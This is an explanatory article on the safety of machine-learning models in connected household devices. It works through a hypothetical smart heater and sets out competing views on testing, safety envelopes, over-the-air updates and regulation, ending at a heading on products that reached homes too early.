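# Machine-Learning Automation in Connected Devices: Rushed Deployment, Tuning to Tests and Safety Limits in Unfamiliar Conditions

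## How learned models come to control physical products

A connected device is a physical object with sensors, a processor, a network link and usually a way to act on its surroundings. Thermostats, smoke alarms, robot vacuums and modern cars are all examples, and together such devices make up the internet of things (IoT). *IoT Definitions* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, requires only one sensor or actuator (a part that does something physical, such as a motor, valve or switch) and one network interface. NIST uses "product" to mean the device together with any gateway box, phone app or cloud service that a buyer needs for more than basic use. A bedroom heater, for example, may depend on a server its owner doesn't know about.

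Engineers used to write the rules in these products by hand, such as switching on the heating when the room falls below 19 °C. Makers now give parts of that job to learned models, which are software fitted to data. Nobody can write a rule that recognises a spoken word in every accent and every noisy kitchen, but a model can learn to do so from recordings. By 2020, according to *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020), Amazon, Apple, Google and others had wake-word models running on billions of devices. An error in a wake-word model wastes a few seconds, but an error in a model that controls a heating element or a brake can have more serious consequences.

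### The control loop

FCW's *NIST takes a stab at defining IoT* (2016) describes a simple case in which a motion sensor sends a measurement over a communications channel to software, which turns off the light if the room is empty. When the software includes a learned model, the model turns the measurement into an estimate ("probably empty"), a decision rule turns the estimate into a command, and an actuator carries the command out. This changes the room, and the sensor then measures the changed room. The network can carry measurements and commands, and it lets the maker send new software after the sale.

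The example here and in later calculations is a hypothetical networked 1,500-watt space heater installed in a million homes. Once a minute, an infrared sensor scans the room, and a learned occupancy model on the heater's own chip outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the room is to be empty. The heater runs when the room is cold and occupied and switches off when it is empty. A thermal switch cuts the power if the heater's surface reaches 90 °C, whatever the model's output. This fixed limit is a simple safety envelope, a boundary that the designers intend the product never to cross.

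Even this small product forms a feedback loop, because its actions change what it senses. An infrared sensor detects a person by the contrast between a warm body and a cooler background, and that contrast shrinks as the heater warms the room.

### Where the model runs

The cheapest place to run a model is the device's own chip, usually a microcontroller, which is a small low-power computer. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical limits of a few hundred kilobytes of memory, a clock speed of 40 to 400 megahertz and a power budget in milliwatts. Such chips are slow. In measurements reported in *Edge Impulse* (2022), a compact person-detection model took about 0.8 seconds per image on one common hobbyist board and 2.3 seconds on another, which is fast enough for a heater but too slow for emergency braking. Running the model on the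 device also lets it work without an internet connection and makes its battery last longer. According to MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, wireless transmission often uses more energy than the computation itself.

A home hub, such as a smart speaker or a box beside the router, runs on mains power and has room for a larger model. Communicating with the hub over the local network adds a short delay to each decision. The devices can keep working during an internet outage, but if the hub fails, every device that relies on it loses its model at once.

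Memory is hardly a constraint for a model that runs in the cloud, but the delay includes the trip to a data centre and back, and it varies with network traffic. A device that cannot reach the server cannot use the model, so the maker must design a fallback for the product to use in the meantime. A heater could keep its current setting or switch off, but each choice is wrong in some homes.

Many products split the work between local and remote models. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, point to Apple's pairing of a server model with a model of roughly three billion parameters on the phone. *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models* describes the usual pattern of 2026 as hybrid, with local models handling routine and time-sensitive work and remote models handling hard or rare cases. This makes good use of a small chip, but the device then needs a connection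 for unusual cases, including storms that may have cut that connection.

### Tuning

Tuning means adjusting a model's training, settings, thresholds or size until it scores well on chosen tests. The test suite is the fixed set of cases on which the product is judged before sale, either by the maker or under a standard.

Engineers first train the model. For the heater, they collect infrared readings and label each one "occupied" or "empty". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, step by step to reduce the "loss", which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on those examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the US National Academies. Even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee correct outputs for readings from a new home.

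Engineers usually train several versions of a model, with different structures, data mixes and settings. They score each version on examples kept out of training and choose the best.

The winning model outputs only a score, so someone has to choose the threshold, the value at which the heater acts. Suppose the maker tests the heater on 1,000 minutes in occupied rooms and 1,000 minutes in empty ones, and treats a heater running unattended as the danger. Both the heater and the figures are invented.

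| Heater switches off when the "empty" score reaches | False alarms (switches off with someone there), per 1,000 occupied minutes | Missed dangers (keeps running with nobody there), per 1,000 empty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 4 |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 avoids 11 missed dangers but adds 90 false alarms. If rooms are empty half the time, the change is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm (90 ÷ 11 ≈ 8.2). Data cannot determine how much worse a missed danger is. The column names also involve a judgement, because a "false alarm" that leaves a frail person without heat on a January night is itself dangerous.

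The last step is to make the model fit the chip. One method is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Engineers choose a range for the numbers, from *r*min to *r*max, and with *b* bits they divide it into equal steps of size

*s* = (*r*max − *r*min) / (2^*b* − 1).

Every number then moves to the nearest step, and any number outside the range moves to the range's edge. With eight bits and a range from −1 to 1, a step is about 0.0078, and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.298. Going from the usual 32 bits to eight cuts memory to a quarter. Another method, pruning, deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Abushahla and colleagues write the general task as a constrained minimisation: find the small model *M̂* that minimises

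(1/|*D*|) Σ *L*(*M̂*(*x*), *y*), subject to Storage(*M̂*) ≤ *C*,

where *D* is the test set, *L* is the loss on an input *x* whose right answer is *y*, and *C* is the memory available. The sum runs over the test set alone. A situation missing from the test set has no weight in the result, however dangerous it is.

Shrinking a model often lowers its average accuracy only slightly. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) cites a case in which removing half the weights of an image classifier lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a small drop in accuracy can be a large increase in errors. In *Deep Microcompression* (2026), researchers cut a network's weights from 148 kilobytes to 16, and accuracy fell from 99.42 to 98.17 percent. Errors more than tripled, from 58 to 183 per 10,000 cases.

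Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantizing language models flipped 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a finding by Hutiri and colleagues that pruning away more than half the weights of voice-command models can sharply widen the accuracy gap between female and male speakers. However, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compared eleven methods on language models and found that common knowledge suffered proportionally more than rare knowledge. Those models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, far too many for a microcontroller, so someone would have to test a heater's shrunken model group by group to learn which cases it hurts most.

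### The tested distribution

The tested distribution is the range of conditions a test suite represents, along with how often each condition appears in it. Distribution shift is any difference between the tested distribution and the conditions of actual use.

The shift can involve something new, such as a sleeper under a thick duvet when every test subject sat in a chair, or familiar things in new proportions. For example, in a holiday flat that stands empty nine-tenths of the time, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 is worthwhile once a missed danger is about as bad as a false alarm ((0.1 × 90) ÷ (0.9 × 11) ≈ 0.9). A threshold that suits the tested homes can therefore be a poor choice for the flat, even though nothing in the flat is unfamiliar and the model's error rates are the same there.

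Even a small change in conditions can degrade a learned controller's performance. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second using control software trained by trial and error. After the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions won easily. A person could see that the track had changed, but the committee notes that existing models have difficulty detecting whether a new input resembles their training data. It adds that resemblance is hard even to define for cameras and similar sensors, because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels.

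### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

Safety engineers give a few ordinary words fixed meanings, which the National Academies committee adapted from an international guide. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level, even though some risk remains.

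The IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical technology, gives the example of a machine that would kill one person about every ten years without protection. Adding a safety function, such as a sensor that triggers a shut-off valve, reduces the risk by a factor of 80, to about one death every 800 years. The accident becomes less frequent but is just as severe. The IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how much they reduce risk, from a factor of 10 to 100 at level 1 up to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at level 4.

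A failure that is rare for any one owner can happen every year across a whole product line. Suppose a million heaters are in use and one in 100,000 causes a house fire each year. Almost no owner would ever see a fire, but the heaters would cause ten a year. Whether ten is tolerable is a question for regulators and the public as much as for engineers.

### Broken parts and unforeseen situations

If the heater's relay welds shut, the element will not switch off. Functional safety covers failures like this. The IEC defines it as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". The general standard, IEC 61508, deals with random hardware failures, like the relay's, and with systematic failures, which people introduce through software bugs, maintenance errors or wrong specifications. Systematic failures are common. In a study of 34 control-system incidents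 published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and cited by the IEC, 44 percent had their primary cause in the specification.

Suppose someone lies still under a thick duvet. The infrared sensor picks up little warmth, the model outputs 0.8 for "empty", and the heater switches off on a freezing night. Every part has worked as intended, but the designers did not plan for this situation. Engineers call protection against such cases the safety of the intended functionality, and the standard for it is ISO 21448. Its official summary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for gaps in the specification and for inadequate performance. It also includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee.

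IEC 61508 and ISO 21448 overlap, since IEC 61508 also counts omissions from the specification as failures. Learned models make the two standards even harder to separate, because nobody specified which infrared sensor readings indicate an empty room. ISO 21448 also applies only to road vehicles, though a heater maker can borrow its methods.

IEC 61508 applies across industries, but the draft scope of its third edition, reproduced in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, excludes any system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than level 1 performance. The draft allows some classes of AI software, one of them only if it meets extra requirements in a separate document. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the third edition's expected date, and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

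Makers can also keep the model out of the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. The invented heater has the second arrangement. Its maker could class the occupancy model as a comfort feature and the 90 °C switch as the safety function. The maker could then apply the safety standard to the switch alone, and the analysis would not cover the person under the duvet.

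### Starting from hazards, starting from data

In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, contrasts how safety engineers and machine-learning teams begin their work. Traditionally, safety engineers first define the conditions in which the product will operate. They divide those conditions into scenarios, ask what could go wrong in each, estimate likelihood and severity, and settle what risk society will accept. Only then do they design and validate the product. Machine-learning teams traditionally start by gathering as much data as they can from as many sources as possible, including much that was collected for other purposes. For the heater, safety engineers would list scenarios involving duvets, dogs and sleeping infants, while a machine-learning team might gather a million readings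 from office meeting rooms because those readings were already available.

Machine-learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if actual use is concentrated where the data are sparse. The National Academies committee's most important finding was the divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who it said barely interact. It wrote that machine-learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks". The committee mainly considered cars, aircraft and medical equipment, so its finding applies to household devices only by analogy.

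The committee also noted that a 5 percent error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems must have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure measures mistakes per picture, safety standards usually measure dangerous failures per hour, and a single misread frame seldom causes an accident. Even allowing generously for these differences, the gap is enormous, and the committee considered it "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

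Dietterich is more hopeful about combining the methods, and proposes collecting training data for every scenario on the hazard list, then checking how the model behaves between the examples. For two neighbouring examples *x*₁ and *x*₂, the engineer finds the largest gap between the model's output at points on the line joining them and a straight-line blend of its outputs at the two ends. A small gap means the output doesn't swing wildly along that line. Dietterich concedes that the known techniques for computing this gap may not scale to large models. The check also doesn't cover scenarios missing from the hazard list, and the textbook chapter *Safety* warns that no hazard-analysis technique can guarantee a complete list.

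That chapter advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build safety around it. It borrows safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a rupture less likely, but any rupture that does occur happens at higher pressure and does more damage. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thinner walls. By this analogy, making the occupancy model more accurate is like thickening the walls, and the 90 °C switch is like a relief valve, though it responds only to heat.

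## Four views on making these products safe

The heater's occupancy model wrongly classifies a room as empty when someone is asleep under a duvet, and specialists would disagree about what to do. Standards bodies would tend to add this case to the test suite. Researchers who design safeguards would fit a simple mechanism that keeps the room from getting dangerously cold, whatever the model's output. Many developers would sell the heater, find such cases once people are using it, and send out a correction. Critics of the industry would ask why the maker used a model for this job at all. These positions come mostly from debates about cars, aircraft and hackable gadgets, so their reasoning doesn't all apply equally well to a household heater.

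### Test and certify

Standards bodies and rating organisations believe a good test gives every maker the same target and lets buyers compare products. They see nothing wrong with tuning a product until it passes, because that is the test's purpose.

Smoke alarms are a good household example, though most don't need a learned model. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217*, almost three in five US home fire deaths between 2014 and 2018 happened in properties without working smoke alarms. When an alarm was present but failed, the most common reason was that someone had deliberately disconnected it, often to stop it going off during cooking. The organisation therefore added a cooking test to its smoke alarm standard. A technician mounts the alarm ten feet from an electric oven and broils frozen hamburger patties at full power. The alarm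 must stay silent until the smoke reaches a set density.

A maker who adjusts an alarm until it passes the test has produced one that people are less likely to unplug. Tuning here makes the home safer as well as raising the score, whereas the usual worry is that it raises only the score. A standard can also include tests that require a prompt response to real fires, so that nobody passes by making the alarm insensitive.

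Rating organisations encourage manufacturers to compete on safety. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and awards them stars, admits in *How To Read The Stars* that a rating "can never fully capture the complexity of the real world", but argues that high standards have led to better cars. It also keeps changing its tests, which it describes in *Understanding safety features* as a way of driving manufacturers towards safer designs. A manufacturer that has tuned a car to the previous test then has to improve it again.

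The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American counterpart, works similarly. WardsAuto (2026) reports that the institute tightened the criteria for its safety awards partly because dealer surveys suggest good ratings help sell cars. Despite the tighter criteria, 63 vehicles had qualified by late March, 15 more than a year earlier. More than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested met one crash-prevention requirement, which IIHS takes as a sign of fast progress.

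Certification of products that contain AI is much newer. In October 2025 the testing company UL Solutions published UL 3115, a framework for assessing such products on robustness, reliability, security and several other qualities. The first certificates followed in March 2026, and UL Solutions (2026) lists an energy management system from Qcells among the recipients. The company calls independent testing and certification "essential to building trust" and says it emphasises monitoring and recertification because AI systems change over time. So far, however, its reviewers only read documents that the customer submits, and UL Solutions says that no physical testing takes place. This kind of certification therefore lacks the hamburger test's main strength, which is that anyone with an oven and the same patties can repeat it.

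For the heater, a standards committee could require every occupancy model to detect a motionless sleeper under duvets of several thicknesses, in rooms at several temperatures. Every maker would then have to solve the problem, including those that had never thought of it. However, the committee would include this test only if someone first pointed out that duvets can affect detection.

### Contain the model

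Laboratory tests can include duvets but not everything else a person might sleep under. Researchers in runtime assurance (checking and limiting a system's actions while it operates) conclude that safety should not depend on the model being right. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), modern control software has become too complex for traditional verification. Engineers can instead verify a small, simple component that sits between the model and the actuator.

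Let *S* be the set of states that the designers consider safe. A gate passes on the model's command only if that command will keep the product inside *S*, and otherwise substitutes a backup command. If the gate always judges correctly, and a backup command that keeps the product inside *S* always exists, then a product that starts in *S* stays in *S*. This central argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. The heater's thermal switch is a crude version of such a gate, with "surface below 90 °C" as *S* and cutting the power as the backup, so the surface would not overheat even if the occupancy model output random numbers.

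This design is attractive for connected products because engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the maker's safety argument, which concerns only the gate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promised benefit "separation". Without it, a maker who releases a new model every month would need to certify the whole product every month. The 2021 tutorial accordingly presents runtime assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers.

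Another reason for a gate is that engineers can penalise dangerous behaviour during training, but the penalty normally applies to an average. A heater that leaves someone freezing on one night in a million has a very low average penalty, even though that night is dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, notes that limits on the expected penalty cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. It recommends that a learned model propose each action and an independent mechanism authorise it. An alarm alone would not be enough, because the mechanism must have the authority to intervene.

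Engineers can build a safety check around a machine-learning controller in several ways. In a Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over when the advanced one nears an unsafe state. Control barrier functions limit how quickly a system may move towards such a state.

According to *Physical AI*, the gate must act in time, work from recent measurements and have a feasible alternative to the command it rejects. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions under which separation holds, and that one widely used way of certifying these systems violates those conditions.

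The 90 °C switch does not protect the sleeper under the duvet from the cold. Designers could add a lower limit that turns the heater on whenever the room falls to 12 °C. This would protect the sleeper without the device having to recognise that anyone is there, but it would also run the heater in empty rooms on cold nights, which is the danger the maker was trying to avoid. People still have to choose the limit that a gate enforces, just as they choose the model's threshold.

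### Deploy, observe and update

Nobody thought of the duvet before the heater went on sale, and many developers doubt that more planning would have helped. Suppose the model leaves someone dangerously cold once in ten million heater-nights. A laboratory that runs 100 heaters for 100 nights has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing this. A million heaters in homes would produce a case roughly every ten nights. These developers conclude that only large-scale use can reveal what the tests should have contained.

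Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has long made this argument about cars. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) predicted that regulators around the world would want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving cars. Tesla's customers were then supplying just over 3 million miles a day, so reaching 6 billion at that rate would take about five and a half years. The system learns sooner with a larger fleet. In January 2026 Musk estimated that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity," as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). The long tail is the many unusual situations that each occur rarely. Tesla's fleet has now passed 10 billion miles, according to The Next Web (2026), although Musk said in April that customers'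 cars would not drive unsupervised before the last quarter of the year.

Makers of home robots have to deal with even more varied conditions, since every home has different furniture, pets and habits. Bernt Børnich runs 1X, which makes the humanoid household robot NEO Gamma. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* reports his view that the best way to get enough training data is to have the robot work in many different homes, since online videos and simulations cannot supply enough. Maginative's *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots* (2025) says that Børnich wanted early adopters to help teach the robot how to behave, and that a remote human operator was still involved in most tasks.

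Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended gradual release for AI in general. In a 2023 statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he recommends "early and frequent contact with reality" to avoid unnoticed prediction errors. He also suggests releasing many slightly better versions instead of occasional large upgrades. Each version then differs little from one that people have already used, which should make surprises smaller.

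A network connection can let manufacturers fix flaws quickly. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to fix a software vulnerability, whereas in 2016 Tesla sent a security patch to all its Model S cars overnight. A flaw does more harm the more often it causes trouble and the longer it stays in use, and a remote update can cut its time in use from months to hours.

The moral part of the argument concerns the harm done by waiting. Musk wrote in 2016 that Tesla's partly automated driving was already safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or lawsuits. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, estimated that harm in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are 10 percent safer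 than an average human driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, so the cars arrive only in 2040 but reach the same share of miles in 30 years. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. An early start saved more lives in the long run in all 500 possible futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

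Those dates have slipped, but the structure of the argument still holds. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive a tenth of all miles would prevent about 370 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of miles would prevent about 26,600. Most of the benefit therefore comes later, and releasing cars early brings it sooner only if early sales lead to better cars or wider use. Kalra would probably release the cars at some point between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a crash could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry.

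In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin blames public attitudes for the delay. He notes that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, and argues that people therefore compare machines with an idealised version of themselves. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and few of those deaths make the news.

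How well this applies to the home depends on what the product replaces. An ordinary thermostat may do so little harm that delaying a learned replacement would matter little. But if a model could reliably distinguish hamburger smoke from a sofa fire, more people would leave their smoke alarms connected, and each year of delay would result in avoidable deaths.

### Restrain

A maker that learns about a rare failure from its customers learns only after one of them has suffered it, so critics of the industry ask who bears the harm and who profits. Security specialist Bruce Schneier set out the economic side in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (Schneier on Security, 2017). In October 2016, an attacker had used millions of insecure webcams, video recorders and routers to knock Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline. The devices had been cheap and still worked, and their owners knew none of the victims.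 The sellers had moved on to newer models, so neither group had any reason to pay for better security. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale an externality, and Schneier argues that a market will not correct it on its own.

Schneier was writing about hacking, and his argument only partly fits a heater with a faulty model. The heater will often harm the buyer's own family, so less of the harm falls on other people. But a fire can spread to the flat next door, and a landlord may choose a tenant's heater. Buyers also cannot tell in a shop whether a heater fails once in a million nights or once in ten million, so a maker gains few sales by paying for the extra safety.

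Schneier also describes a clash between two ways of working. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and buildings try to get things right the first time because mistakes can kill people. Software companies release quickly and fix problems later, which is tolerable when the worst result is a lost spreadsheet. Connected devices bring the software approach to products that can injure people. Many cheap devices cannot be patched at all, and remote patching, which looks useful in a Tesla, may give attackers a new way in.

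The remedies in Schneier's essay include mandatory good practice in testing and patching, liability for companies that neglect it, a new government agency, and a rule that devices keep some basic function when disconnected. Schneier would also keep computers out of some things altogether. Schneier bases the case for government action on history, saying in a 2018 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *We Must Slow Innovation in Internet-Connected Things, Says Bruce Schneier* that no industry has ever improved safety or security until governments forced it to. Schneier on Security's *On Robots Killing People*, which Schneier wrote with Davi Ottenheimer in 2023, gives steam boilers as an example. Companies claimed that the machines were too complex for hurried safety rules, and regulation came only after an explosion at a shoe factory in 1905.

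Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years and now applies the same reasoning to household robots and medical devices. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) covers a conference where Koopman complained of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". He thinks developers also need to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity and how people interact with machines.

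In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen (2024) answer the argument from lives saved. They accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. They imagine cars that halve total deaths, but with every remaining victim a child getting on or off a school bus. The public might well refuse such cars despite the lower total. Early release raises the same concern, because it exposes today's road users to risks for the benefit of future ones.

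An average can also hide harm that the automation itself does. Suppose older cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, and the same cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 80. A maker adds both the braking and a computer driver, and the new cars cause 90. The new car looks 10 percent safer than the old one, but the computer driver has added ten deaths. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. A heater maker could hide the harm from a poor occupancy model in the same way, by also installing a better thermal switch and comparing the new heater with those from a decade ago.

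They also object on statistical grounds. US driving causes about one death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each. Slotkin's more recent figure for Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis, is more than 220 million miles. At the average US rate, that distance would produce about three deaths, which is still a small number from which to judge a death rate. And because every car runs the same software, one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that the earlier record gave no reason to expect. Koopman repeated the point in the September 2026 podcast *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman*, whose summary warns that past performance does not prove safety at massive scale or in new cities.

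For these reasons, Koopman puts the burden of proof on the maker, who would meet it with a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Koopman thinks the car industry's usual definition of safety, the "absence of unreasonable risk", is too weak because it amounts to not being dangerous enough to recall. A safety case also requires the maker to disclose what it knows. In 2023 testimony to Congress, reported by AutoVision News, Koopman said that companies had shown they would be "as opaque as possible about reliability and safety".

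The strictest version of restraint would keep learned models out of every function whose failure can injure someone. Neither Schneier nor Koopman goes that far in these texts, and Schneier's wish to leave some things uncomputerised is about computers and connections in general. Such a rule would let the heater's model suggest a schedule or warm the bedroom before its owner came home, but not turn off the heat on a freezing night. Nobody would have to estimate how often the model fails. However, the rule would also forbid a smoke alarm that relied on a model to distinguish between smoke from cooking hamburgers and smoke from a fire, even if the alarm saved lives.

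### Mixed positions

Most of these people hold more than one view. Koopman denies that testing produces safety, but he is also the primary author of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, according to his 2023 testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. He wants the government to make manufacturers follow such standards. Schneier's list of tools in ITPro Today's *Security Expert Bruce Schneier on Regulating IoT* includes licensing and testing requirements as well as liability. Runtime-assurance researchers promote faster updates as a benefit of their method. Musk talks about learning from customers, but he also wrote that every Tesla release first goes through extensive internal validation.

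In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith responds to the incident in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, combining several of the views. Smith argues that the industry's definition of an acceptable fallback needs a minimum standard, one that a car simply pausing in moving traffic would not meet. Smith also wants developers to plan for emergencies with local officials, and wants Waymo to explain publicly what went wrong and say when it has fixed the problem.

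Supporters of the four views disagree about what should protect people when tests miss something, and about how much the maker must show before the first sale. Hardly any of them oppose testing, safeguards or updates in principle, and none promises a product that never fails.

### The questions that divide them

Five questions of fact account for much of the disagreement.

1. Do makers rush? If competition leads companies to release products before they understand the hazards, the case for restraint is strong, because the other approaches all rely on makers to do careful work that nobody forces them to do. If makers are already cautious, new rules would mainly add delay.

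2. What does a passed test show about rare failures? Certification is most valuable if products that do well in the laboratory also do well in homes. A test suite might instead rule out common failures while leaving the rare, dangerous ones untouched, however honestly the maker tuned the product.

3. Do safety envelopes hold in conditions that nobody tested? A gate has its own sensors, limits and fallback. A power cut or a blocked sensor that disables these along with the model would remove the protection just when the product needs it.

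4. Do updates repair failures in time? The maker has to notice the problem, find its cause and write a correction that doesn't create a new fault. The device then has to be online to receive it. For the sleeper under the duvet, the relevant deadline may be a single night.

5. Do broader models help? A model trained on a wide range of text and images might recognise a duvet with someone under it even though no engineer at the heater company had thought of one. That would weaken the assumption, common to all four views, that unfamiliar conditions are where learned models do worst. Such a model is too large for the heater's chip, though, so the heater would need a connection to reach it.

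## Do makers of connected devices automate too fast?

A company sells a learned product too early if more testing would have prevented harm worth more than the delay would have cost. Suppose the heater company's engineers ask for three more months to test the occupancy model. A company that thinks only about money will agree if

*s* × *N* × Δ*p* × *H* > *D*.

*N* is the number of heaters the company will sell, Δ*p* is how much the extra testing would lower each heater's chance of injuring someone, and *H* is the cost of one injury. Their product is the value of the harm prevented. The company bears only a share, *s*, of that harm through compensation, recalls and lost sales. *D* is the profit it gives up by waiting.

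For example, delaying the sale of a million heaters might lower each heater's chance of causing an injury by 0.00001 (one in 100,000) and reduce the company's profit by $2 million. If each injury costs $500,000, the delay prevents ten injuries and is worth $5 million to society, or $3 million after subtracting the lost profit. The company delays only if *s*, the share of injury costs it bears, is above 0.4. At 0.3, waiting would save it $1.5 million and cost it $2 million, so it sells now, even if nobody there is reckless.

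But nobody knows Δ*p* before running the tests, and a team that has never thought of duvets will see little point in testing for them. The rule also leaves out any harm caused by waiting. If a better smoke alarm would prevent $4 million worth of fire injuries during those three months, delaying it would leave society $1 million worse off (5 − 4 − 2 = −1).

### Why a maker might hurry

The delay in the example costs $2 per heater, which would halve the profit of a company that earns only $4 on each one. Some makers accept a small margin on the hardware because they expect to earn more from subscriptions. Alilo sells a talking bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). If a million devices each brought in that fee, a three-month delay would postpone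 about $15 million in revenue. But subscriptions can also make a company more careful, since a customer who cancels after a frightening night might otherwise have paid for years.

Competition between platforms raises the cost of delay further. Amazon and Google both put language models into their home assistants in 2025 and 2026, and a household that owns one company's speaker has a reason to buy locks and thermostats that work with it. Suppose a rival's head start raises the heater company's loss from $2 million to $6 million. The company would then sell at once even if it had to pay for every injury, because delay would prevent only $5 million of harm. Society would lose much less than $6 million from the delay, since most of the company's missing profit would go to the rival. A rule that makes both companies wait can solve this problem, even though making them pay for harm cannot. Arnold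 and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, say competitive pressure makes such accidents more likely, although they illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and do not measure the effect.

Buyers could reward companies for testing longer if they could tell which products were better tested. The delay prevents $5 of expected harm per heater at a cost of $2, so an informed buyer would pay $2 more for the better-tested heater. In a shop, though, the two heaters look the same, and even basic labels can mislead. Child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18.

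Some of the harm is an externality of the kind Schneier describes, such as a fire that spreads next door. A company may also be too small to pay. Ten injuries cost $5 million, but an uninsured company with $1 million in assets can pay at most a fifth of that, whatever a court orders.

Several companies usually share responsibility for a connected product. One makes the chip, another trains the model, a third runs the servers and a fourth sells the product under its brand. When a cloud outage disrupted smart beds in October 2025, the bed's maker did not control the servers that had failed. If four companies each expect to pay for a quarter of any harm, victims are fully compensated, but the brand pays only its quarter while bearing the whole cost of a delay, so it has little reason to wait. R.J. Cross, who leads AI toy research at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, complains that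 AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children and then leave it to toymakers to make them safe. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13.

Being able to send a correction later also makes testing seem less valuable. If an update would prevent 90 percent of the harm, three months of extra testing would prevent only the remaining $500,000 worth, and selling now is better for both society and the company. If an update would prevent only half the harm, the extra testing would prevent $2.5 million worth. Waiting is then better for society, but the company will wait only if it pays for more than 80 percent of the harm. A maker that overestimates its ability to repair a product will therefore sell too soon, even if it counts every injury.

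### Products that reached homes too early

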